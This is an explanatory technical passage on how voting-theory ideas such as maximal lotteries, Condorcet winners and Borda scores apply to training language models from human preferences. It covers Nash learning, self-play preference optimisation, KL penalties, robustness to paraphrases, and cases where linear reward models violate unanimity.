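In a simulation with 900 voters, three options and 50 balls, the Condorcet winner's label was on at least 90% of the balls from round 177 onwards, except in three rounds. By round 177, only 160 voters had been consulted. The process takes much longer when majority preferences form a cycle. For such cases, Brandl and Brandt used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds in one simulation, and 50,000 balls and 10 million rounds in another.

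This process differs from Borda because the contents of the urn change. If the urn held equal numbers of each label and voters never relabeled the balls, each option would win in proportion to its Borda score (counting a comparison with itself as a tie). In the care-home example, A would get 34% of the wins, B 36% and C 30%. An ordinary reward model also learns from a fixed mix of comparisons. Training methods that approach the maximal lottery instead compare a model's responses with those of an opponent that changes during training.

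### More support can mean a lower probability

A response can lose probability when raters move it up their rankings. Suppose that five of the 25 raters who put C first had ranked the responses C, B, A, while everyone else voted as in the original care-home example. A's margin over B would then be 0.20 instead of 0.30, and the lottery would be 56% A, 22% B and 22% C. If those five raters then moved A above B, the votes would match the original example, and A's probability would fall to 50%.

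This happens because A's stronger win over B makes B a worse choice. B beats C, so when B is chosen less often, C is chosen more often and A less often.

Maximal lotteries do give a weaker guarantee. If a change in the votes increases only A's margin over B, A's probability cannot fall relative to B's. In the example, the ratio is 2.5 before and after the change. This protection is real but would probably not satisfy the five raters, who wanted A to appear more often. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method, which do not randomise, avoid the problem but violate participation.

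### Sudden jumps

The lottery can also change abruptly. Suppose that some of the 35 raters with the ranking B, C, A move A from last place to first:

| Raters who switch | A against C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–60 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 45–55 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 9 | 49–51 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 11 | 51–49 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first nine converts don't change A's probability. With exactly ten, A and C tie, and every lottery from an even split between them to 100% for A is maximal. Once the eleventh has switched, A is the Condorcet winner and gets 100%. The rule is continuous in the technical sense that the theorems require, because all the lotteries in between are maximal at the tie, but a trained model still has to end up on one side of the jump or the other.

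*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that a shift in the population of raters can change the lottery a great deal even if no majority changes direction, because the lottery depends only on the relative sizes of the margins. If all three margins in the care-home example were a hundredth as large, the lottery would still be 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. But if just one rater in a thousand then switched from A to B, C's share would fall from 30% to 12.5%. With the original margins, the same switch would hardly change the lottery. A developer who estimates small margins from a few hundred comparisons could easily get such a lottery wrong.

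Any rule that follows the majority switches from one response to the other when a 49–51 vote becomes 51–49, even with only two responses. Picking a random rater's favourite avoids this abrupt switch, but sometimes gives a response that nearly everyone dislikes. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and William Gehrlein, in which simple majority rule produced higher expected satisfaction than picking a random voter's favourite when there were two options. The switch also does little harm when raters like the two responses about equally. It is more worrying when the two halves of the population feel strongly, or when the result depends on who happened to be hired as a rater.

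### Different answers to the same question

Two people could ask the same chatbot about a parent with dementia, and one might get a recommendation while the other gets a referral to a professional. If the answers differed only by chance, the second person could reasonably call this unfair.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* acknowledges that lotteries would be highly controversial in elections such as the US presidential election. It describes them as more suitable for decisions a group makes often, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next, because good and bad draws even out over time. A chatbot makes far more draws than a lunch group, but they even out across all its users, and someone who asks only once about a father's care has no later draws to offset a bad one.

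When majority preferences form a cycle, giving everyone the same response isn't always fairer than using a lottery, because the same people lose every time. If the model always gives A, the 35 raters who put A last always get their worst response, whereas under the lottery they get it half the time. Language models also normally choose their words partly at random, so users already get different answers to the same question, with probabilities that nobody chose as a compromise. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives everyone the same response anyway.

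It would often be better to vary the answer for a reason than at random. A model could ask whether the user wants a recommendation or help thinking the decision through, which would suit many of the raters who chose A or B for themselves. Asking would not settle disagreements about what other people should be told. Some of the 35 object to a machine advising anyone to move a parent against the parent's wishes, even if it first asks what kind of help the user wants.

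## How can a language model be trained towards a maximal lottery?

A developer who has a list of responses and knows every majority margin can find the maximal lottery with a linear program. A language model has far too many possible responses for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the program would need a variable and a constraint for each one. Training therefore has to rely on the few responses that the model writes.

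According to Halpern and colleagues, the linear program still works for a single prompt with a short list of candidates. For open-ended text, methods instead approach the lottery through *self-play*, in which a model improves by competing against versions of itself.

### A game between two policies

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first treating learning from human feedback as a game between two policies. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, developed the idea for language models and gave it its name, often shortened to NLHF. The objective is

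$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to a response from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The policy $\pi^*$ does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. It is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution to this problem is the maximal lottery, provided there is no KL penalty and texts have a maximum length. Their proof uses the fact that, if ties count as half a win, the majority margin of one response over another is twice its win rate minus one. Doubling every payoff and subtracting a constant does not change which strategy is best, so the game has the same solutions whether the payoffs are win rates or majority margins. A policy can also choose its responses to each prompt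 independently, so the game splits into one game per prompt.

How ties are scored matters because two policies will often give the same response. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and a tie counts as zero. A policy that always gives A then scores zero against an opponent that does the same. The best strategy is then to give A only 40% of the time and B 60%, even though most raters prefer A. When a tie counts as half a win, the best strategy is always to give A.

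Munos and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the two sides' win rates always add to 1. Real data usually record only which response a rater picked. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that such data still lead to the maximal lottery if indifferent raters pick at random. They recommend shuffling the order of the two responses, since an indifferent rater may tend to pick whichever comes first.

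### A model that compares two responses

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. A preference model can represent a majority cycle because it doesn't have to give each response a single score.

It should also depend less on which responses raters happened to compare. In the colour example, adding comparisons with green raised red's score above blue's. A preference model directly estimates how often raters prefer red to blue, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, comparisons with green don't affect that estimate. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the estimates will still be better for the kinds of responses that raters saw often.

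Munos and colleagues trained preference models and reward models on 92,820 human comparisons of text summaries. At three billion parameters, the preference model agreed with raters on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. The small gap suggests that one score per summary captured most of what these raters cared about.

A reward model can score a response on its own, but a preference model always needs a second response for comparison, so it takes more compute to use.

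### Rewarding each response by its win rate

The simplest algorithm is self-play preference optimisation (SPO), from Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a language model, one round has four steps:

1. The model writes $k$ responses to a prompt.
2. The preference model compares every pair of them.
3. Each response receives its average win rate against the others as its reward:

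$$r_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

4. An ordinary reinforcement learning step makes the responses with high rewards more likely.

The next round starts with fresh responses from the updated model.

In the care-home example, suppose the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often. The rewards in the first round then follow the Borda scores, so B gains the most. Ordinary RLHF would keep rewarding B, but under SPO the rewards change as the model does. As B becomes more common, A's average win rate rises because A beats B, and C's falls because B beats C. The three rewards become equal when the model reaches the maximal lottery.

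Swamy and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF might also approach the lottery on average if developers kept collecting comparisons of the current model's responses and refitted the reward model often enough. But in their test on cyclic preferences, when they updated the reward model continuously, the policy usually converged on a single option.

Earlier methods trained two competing models, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one model playing against itself is enough. If two identical copies play each other, both get the same rewards because the game is symmetric, so they make the same updates and remain identical. Training one model saves memory and avoids the instability common when two networks train against each other.

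Their guarantee holds for any learning algorithm with *no regret*. Over many rounds, such an algorithm does almost as well on average as the best single response would have done against the same opponents. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the most by which it can fall short, per round, after $T$ rounds. The policy's margin against itself is always zero, so for every response $y$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(y, \pi_t) \;\le\; \varepsilon_T$$

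The left side is the margin of $y$ against the average of all the policies so far. No response can therefore beat that average by more than $\varepsilon_T$, so the average is close to a maximal lottery. The bound $\varepsilon_T$ usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, but like $1/T$ when one response is clearly the best.

### Why the latest policy can go in circles

This guarantee covers the average of all the policies, not the one at the end of training. The difference shows up in the care-home example if we multiply each response's probability by $e^{\eta w}$ in every round, where $w$ is its win rate against the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescale. With a large step size of 10, the policy swings between the responses:

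| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 12% | 2% | 86% |
| 13 | 5% | 94% | 1% |

Once the model mostly gives A, C earns the highest reward because it beats A. B then overtakes C, and A overtakes B. A developer who stopped at round 4 would ship a model that recommends a course of action, while stopping at round 9 would produce one that refers people to a professional.

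Smaller steps slow the circling but do not end it. Let $p^*$ be the maximal lottery and $m_t(y)$ the margin of $y$ against the current policy. In a cycle where the lottery includes every response, one round changes the distance from the lottery by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, m_t(y)/2}$$

The margins $m_t(y)$ average to zero under $\pi_t$. Since the exponential function curves upwards, the sum is greater than 1 unless every margin is zero, so each round moves the policy further from the lottery. The average over all rounds still approaches the lottery if the steps are small enough.

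Swamy and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot. They trained it on cyclic preferences over the direction in which it finished, so that each direction lost to the one just ahead of it. During training, the robot's finishing point moved in full circles and matched the expected solution only on average.

To use the average policy, a company would have to keep many past models and pick one at random for each conversation, which is expensive with large models. Averaging the models' weights does not generally average their probabilities. The practical version of SPO keeps whichever past policy does best on validation data, but when preferences form a cycle, that policy may not resemble the lottery. Swamy and colleagues mention a variant, optimistic mirror descent, whose final policy does converge.

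### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD (for "mirror descent"), so that the final policy converges. They add the KL penalty to the game itself, charging each player for moving away from the starting model:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

This game always has exactly one equilibrium, $\pi^*_\tau$. Each round of Nash-MD has three steps:

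1. Blend the current policy with the starting model: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Find each response's win rate against this blend.
3. Raise the probability of responses that beat the blend: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$.

The blend pulls the policy back a little in every round, which counteracts the outward drift of plain self-play. The random relabelling in the urn process from the previous section does a similar job. Munos and colleagues prove that

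$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) + 2\eta^2$$

Each round shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a fraction $\eta\tau$ and adds an error of at most $2\eta^2$. If the step size $\eta$ falls at the right rate, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The developer needs to store only the current policy and the starting model.

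The bound is weak when the penalty is small. Munos and colleagues used $\tau = 0.008$ in their experiments. At that value, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 rounds, so the policy could be nothing like the equilibrium. The proof also assumes exact win rates and a policy that can set each response's probability separately.

The version for real language models is simpler. It samples one response from the current policy and another from the blend, uses the preference model to judge which is better, and adjusts the policy by one small step. The share of the starting model in the blend becomes a separate setting, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the current policy is compared with itself, and at $\beta = 1$ it is compared only with the starting model.

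### What the KL penalty does to the voting guarantees

With the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)/\tau}$$

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, with a response's win rate against the policy in place of its reward. Every response that the starting model could write keeps some probability, so a Condorcet winner no longer gets 100%, and responses outside the Smith set no longer get exactly zero.

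In the care-home example, if the starting model gives the three responses equally often, the equilibrium depends on $\tau$ as follows:

| Penalty weight $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| None (maximal lottery) | 50% | 20% | 30% |

If there are only two responses and a share $w$ of raters prefers the first, the penalised equilibrium multiplies the starting model's odds of giving that response by $e^{(w - 1/2)/\tau}$. With $\tau$ at 0.008, a 60–40 majority multiplies the odds by about 270,000, which is nearly always decisive. A 51–49 majority multiplies them by only 3.5, which can be too little to overcome the starting model's bias towards the other response. If the starting model gave the majority's choice a tenth as often as the other response, the trained model would give it only about 26% of the time.

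On the other hand, the penalty removes the sudden jumps of the pure lottery and makes near-copies less troublesome. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery, however close the copy is. For example, if 50.1% of raters prefer the copy to a response that was the Condorcet winner, the copy can take all of that response's probability. With $\tau$ at 0.008, the same preference changes the odds between the two by only 13%.

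The penalty can also make Nash learning and RLHF disagree when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Without a penalty, both methods would always give the best response, but a penalty may prevent this. Suppose the policy must either always give the middle response or give the best one a third of the time and the worst one otherwise. RLHF would choose the mix, which has the higher average score (0.73 against 0.69). Nash learning would choose the middle response, because a random rater would prefer it to a draw from the mix 50.5% of the time.

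Halpern and colleagues report that, with the penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee on average satisfaction if we compare it only with policies that stay equally close to the starting model.

### Which payoffs preserve the guarantees

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if the payoff is some function $f$ of the win rate instead of the win rate itself. They assume that no two different responses tie, that there is no KL penalty, and that $f$ has no jump at one half. They then find exactly which functions work:

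| Guarantee | Condition on the payoff |
|---|---|
| The policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | $f(t) \ge f(\tfrac12)$ for $t > \tfrac12$, and $f(t) < f(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
| It also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | $f(t) + f(1-t) \ge 2f(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$, and $f(t) < f(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
| It gives only responses from the Smith set | $f(t) + f(1-t) = 2f(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$, and $f(t) < f(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |

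Many payoffs meet all three conditions, including the log-odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds equal the difference between two scores, and the game reduces to maximising the reward as in RLHF. If it doesn't hold, the log-odds game still gives only responses from the Smith set. So RLHF extends naturally to a method that respects majorities, as long as training uses the pairwise comparisons directly and does not first reduce them to one score per response.

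These conditions also apply to errors in a preference model, because its estimates are a distorted version of the true win rates. Shi and colleagues conclude that Nash learning still finds the Condorcet winner if the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair and gives identical responses a win rate of one half.

Staying within the Smith set is harder, because the preference model's estimated probabilities that response A beats B and that B beats A must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this, including the one from Munos and colleagues. That model takes two summaries labelled 1 and 2 as input, and its design doesn't ensure consistent answers when the labels are swapped.

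The proof by Shi and colleagues uses four responses to show how much can go wrong. To put numbers on it, suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next by 65 to 35, and all three beat D by 51 to 49. A flawed preference model gets every majority right, but its estimates are off:

| Response listed first | True win rate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of a contest in the cycle | 0.65 | 0.60 |
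| The loser of a contest in the cycle | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| D, against A, B or C | 0.49 | 0.47 |

A policy that mixes A, B and C equally now scores (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.25)/3 = 0.45 against an opponent that gives any one of them. A policy that always gives D scores at least 0.47, even though D loses to each of the other responses. No policy scores more than 0.47 against an opponent that mixes A, B and C equally, so the solution of the game is to always give D.

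A developer can restore the balance by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which takes twice the computation. Some designs are balanced automatically. In the arrow model that Zhang and colleagues used to represent cycles, for example, swapping two responses reverses the result.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff based on win rates can guarantee *preference matching*, in which a model gives each response with a probability that reflects its support. This is true even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. For example, if 65 of 100 raters prefer one of two responses, a model trained with a payoff that always selects the Condorcet winner gives that response every time rather than 65% of the time.

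### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. They used a single question about the model's favourite colour and ended the prompt just before the colour's name, so the answer was one word. For each group of simulated raters, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one rater at random. They then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, both without a KL penalty.

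| Simulated raters | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| The same five, with only red and blue available | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | green, almost always | each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows match the Borda analysis. Adding green changes the RLHF model's answer from blue to red, while SPO gives the Condorcet winner both times. In the cycle, all three colours have equal support, so the RLHF model's choice of green is arbitrary.

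The experiment was easier for SPO than real training would be. SPO looked up the win rates in the dataset instead of learning a preference model, while RLHF had to learn its reward model. There were also only three possible answers, so a linear program would have found the lottery immediately.

The result for the cycle is the least convincing. Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave SPO a bonus for varied answers and filled 10% of each training batch with the three colours in equal numbers. Both measures push the model towards choosing each colour a third of the time, which was also the correct answer. An uneven cycle, like the one in the care-home example, would be a better test.

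Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on uneven cycles by combining three groups of simulated raters in different proportions, and it found the right probabilities almost exactly. But their policy only chose among three options and was not a language model.

### Performance on real text

Munos and colleagues provide a test on real text, using the summarisation data from earlier. They trained a small language model called T5X-L with RLHF and with several forms of Nash learning, for 10,000 steps each. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged which summaries were better. The results depended heavily on the opponent during training:

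| Share of the starting model in the opponent ($\beta$) | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. Mixing a little of the starting model into the opponent seems to help, but mixing in a lot clearly hurts. The 59.8% figure is the best result from several settings, so it probably overstates the advantage somewhat. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method is superior, and that a fair comparison is difficult because RLHF and Nash learning rely on different learned models.

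The version with $\beta = 0.125$ beat all 13 other models in the comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Three lower-ranked models formed a cycle, in which RLHF beat plain self-play, plain self-play beat the version with $\beta = 0.5$, and that version beat RLHF. All three margins were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The results also depended heavily on the judge, which was an AI model in both comparisons. When Munos and colleagues scored the same models with the preference model used in training, including the KL terms, plain self-play beat RLHF 74% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it won slightly less than half the time. Much of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the preference model that self-play had trained on.

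A high win rate against RLHF also doesn't show that a policy is close to a maximal lottery, because a maximal lottery must win at least half the time against every opponent. A better test would be to train a new model to beat the finished policy and measure how far its win rate exceeds 50%.

Halpern and colleagues say that several recent training methods are based on searching for an equilibrium through self-play. One of these, *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), aims for the Nash equilibrium. Another is an online version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which learns directly from comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that online IPO beat RLHF on the same kind of summarisation task, again with PaLM 2 as the judge. Munos and colleagues also cite a method for conversations with several turns. Its final policy converges, but the speed depends on the rarest response the starting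 model can give.

There is much less evidence of commercial use. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues names no released model trained with Nash learning.

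## What breaks when a rule must generalise from few comparisons?

Unlike an election, training has to generalise to three things that Halpern and colleagues list: unseen responses, unseen prompts and people whom nobody asked. Most of the guarantees in earlier sections assumed exact win rates for a fixed list of responses, and some fail without that assumption. One that fails is unanimity, the requirement that a response everybody prefers should rank higher, which every standard voting rule satisfies.

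### Paraphrases change the winner

As the colour example showed, a response's Borda score depends on which other responses are on the list. Paraphrases lengthen that list, and how many there are depends on how the developer sampled the responses, not on what raters want.

The care-home example shows how much they matter. Suppose raters judge all wordings of an answer alike, and their rankings of A, B and C stay as before:

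| Wordings of A, B, C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.425 | B |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.367 | A |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.510 | 0.430 | 0.530 | C |

Adding a second wording of B makes B lose, because A gains another easy win while B only draws with its own copy. Adding three extra wordings of A gives C three extra wins, enough to move it from last place to first. Any of the three answers can therefore win without any rater changing their mind.

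Ordinary training passes this on to the model. With the second wording of B, the best-fitting scores are about 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and −0.41 for C. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and the KL penalty weight $\tau$ is 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time and B 26%, compared with 33% and 65% under the first wording.

### Robustness to approximate clones

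Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are rarely exact duplicates. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define a property for near-copies. It needs a measure of distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts). Let $r$ be the reward learned from a list of responses, and $r'$ the reward learned after adding a new response $y'$ to the list. Training is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every list and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding any $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of some listed response $y$ gives

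$$|r'(y) - r'(y')| \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \text{ on the original list}$$

The definition requires that near-copies get nearly the same score and that adding one hardly changes any other score. It assumes that the data match the population's true win rates. With sparse data, a near-copy can bring useful new judgments, so the scores should change.

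Standard reward-model training fails this test even for exact copies. The proof uses three groups of simulated raters whose majority preferences form a cycle. Adding a copy of one response changes the top-ranked response from a second one to a third.

The remedy by Procaccia and colleagues is to give crowded responses less weight. Imagine all possible responses as points in a space, and assign each point to the nearest response on the list. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space assigned to $y$. Training then minimises

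$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where the last term is the small penalty on large scores that keeps them finite.

In an example with three responses at corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the weights of the first two to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395, and the original's weight falls to 0.025 because it is in the corner. Together the two have a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone.

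The fitted scores now follow a weighted Borda score, $\sum_z w(z)\,P(y \succ z)$. In the care-home example, B wins in every row of the table if each answer keeps a third of the weight however many wordings it has. But the rule is still a form of Borda, so in the colour example, with equal weights for red, green and blue, red beats blue because of green, although most people prefer blue to red.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on text, using GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard loss, but made little difference under the weighted loss. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

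### What counts as close

The weights depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the space of possible responses, and the theorem holds whichever ones the developer picks. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method requires developers to decide when two responses are close instead of finding duplicates.

That decision can go wrong if an embedding places opposite advice close together, as it might with "You should move your father" and "You should not move your father", which differ by one word. The theorem assumes that a rater's reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two responses. To allow for such a pair, that multiple must be very large, and the guarantee then covers only copies that are even closer together. The two answers also share one region's weight, as if they were paraphrases.

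The choice of space matters too. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the standard loss on a list of every possible response, with each unlisted response judged like its nearest neighbour on the list. In the Paris test, the space was a cube in an embedding with many dimensions. Most points in such a cube probably correspond to no text that anyone would write, so it's hard to say why their volume should decide how much a response counts. (Similar results held for other choices of space.)

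The theory needs reliable win rates for every pair of responses, but in real data a response often appears in only one comparison. The researchers suggest first grouping similar responses and treating each group as one candidate.

### Near-copies and maximal lotteries

Exact clones don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, because the lottery depends on which wording does better, even if the difference is tiny.

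The care-home lottery is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. Suppose a new wording of C wins 60.5% of raters against A, compared with 60% for the old wording, and does equally well against B. Adding it changes the lottery to 49.5% A, 20.8% B and 29.7% for the new wording. The old wording drops from 30% to zero, even though 50.5% of raters prefer it to the new one.

The probabilities of A and B barely change, and this holds generally if the original lottery was the only maximal one. As a copy gets closer to the original, the combined probability of the two wordings approaches what the original had alone. Only the split between them is erratic. Unless the two wordings differ in an important way that the distance measure misses, this is much less serious for users than Borda's problem, where a paraphrase can replace one piece of advice with another.

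### When the model overrules everyone

So far each response could have any score. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, which is how it can score responses that nobody has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call *linear social choice*. Each response $y$ has a known list of features $\phi(y)$, and training chooses only the weights $\theta$ in

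$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$$

A reward model can be built by freezing a language model's embedding and training one final layer on top. Ge and colleagues assume that each rater also ranks responses by applying personal weights to that embedding. They prove that such a model can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

In a small example, responses have two features, directness and warmth. All 100 raters give warmth a weight of 0.7, but 70 give directness a weight of 1 and the other 30 give it −1. The larger group ranks the four responses below in the order K, L, M, N, and the smaller group ranks them N, L, M, K.

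| Response | Directness | Warmth | Borda score | Fitted linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| L | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

All 100 raters prefer L to M, and L's Borda score is twice M's. But the linear model that best fits the complete set of comparisons ranks M above L. Its weights are 0.62 for directness and 0.12 for warmth.

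The raters disagree about five of the six pairs, and in each of these the more direct response wins 70 to 30, whether it is colder, as when K beats M, or warmer, as when M beats N. Fitting these five pairs therefore gives warmth almost no weight. Only the pair L and M favours warmth, but the two are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss, which is 0.71 on that pair, against 0.69 if their scores were equal. To put L ahead, the model would have to give warmth more than half the weight of directness, which would make its predictions for the other five pairs worse. A model that could score each response separately could raise L's score without changing the others.

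This effect depends on disagreement among the raters. If all 100 belonged to the first group, the model could keep enlarging its weights until it got every pair right with confidence. With 30 dissenters, large gaps between scores add heavily to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget, over which a pair has more influence if raters compare it often or if its features differ a lot.

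The proof by Ge and colleagues also uses two features, with three responses and a near-copy of each. It covers Bradley-Terry training and every other convex loss that never falls as the model gets a comparison more wrong, as long as a correct order can have a lower loss than a tie. In the same example, training with these losses violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking and some choice of weights can produce it. In the table, that ranking is K, L, M, N.

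### A Copeland rule for linear models

Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair, which fixes only one of these two failures. Ge and colleagues show that training on majority verdicts satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But no linear method that uses only the winner of each pair can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes no weights fit all the majorities, so the method has to overrule one of them, and it may overrule a unanimous vote because its data doesn't distinguish that from a 51–49 vote.

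Their own proposal, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, keeps that information. It works as follows:

1. Wherever all raters agree about a pair, require the final ranking to agree too.
2. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of others that it beats by majority.
3. Put first the response with the highest Copeland score that some permitted choice of weights can rank first.
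4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue down the list.

In the example, the Copeland scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and weights of 1 and 0.7 produce the order K, L, M, N, so the rule returns that order. In general, the rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if a majority of raters put it first, and a winning response stays first if raters move it up. Computing the ranking requires solving small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses.

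The rule needs only to know which response the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, and developers could estimate both from samples. But one careless click can remove a pair from the unanimous list. The rule also fixes only the ranking of the listed responses, not the weights. Weights of 1 and 0.55 also give the ranking K, L, M, N, as do weights of 1 and 0.9, but only one of these sets ranks a new response with directness 1.3 and warmth 0.5 above L. A rule chosen for its guarantees on the listed responses can therefore rank unseen ones arbitrarily. Ge and colleagues present the rule as theory and did not test it on a language model.

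### Richer models and better data

Unanimity can fail even when the reward model is more expressive than a linear one. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Two features and three raters are enough in both cases. Both proofs assume that raters' own preferences are linear and that the features stay frozen during training.

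For a polynomial of degree $d$, the proof constructs a counterexample from $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear model, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Every model of this kind therefore has a counterexample, but the lists of responses are carefully arranged and get longer as the degree rises. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Nobody has shown how often unanimity fails in a reward model that a company has trained.

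Large groups of raters rarely agree completely, but unanimity can still matter when the voters are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's work. A rule that violates unanimity could then give the lower score to a response that is both more helpful and less toxic, which is harder to excuse.

Changing the training data, instead of the model, can make a linear model respect unanimity. Each comparison has a direction, given by the difference between the two responses' features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the developer rescales every difference to the same length, a linear model respects unanimity for all possible responses, including those outside the training data. This result assumes that at least two voters differ and that the loss is convex and meets some mild conditions.

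The proof is geometric. With such even data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the weight vector $\theta$ and its angle to the voter's own weight vector. If $\theta$ went against a unanimous preference, one could rotate it towards the direction everyone prefers, keeping its length, and so reduce its angle to every voter's vector. The total loss would fall, so $\theta$ can't have been the best fit.

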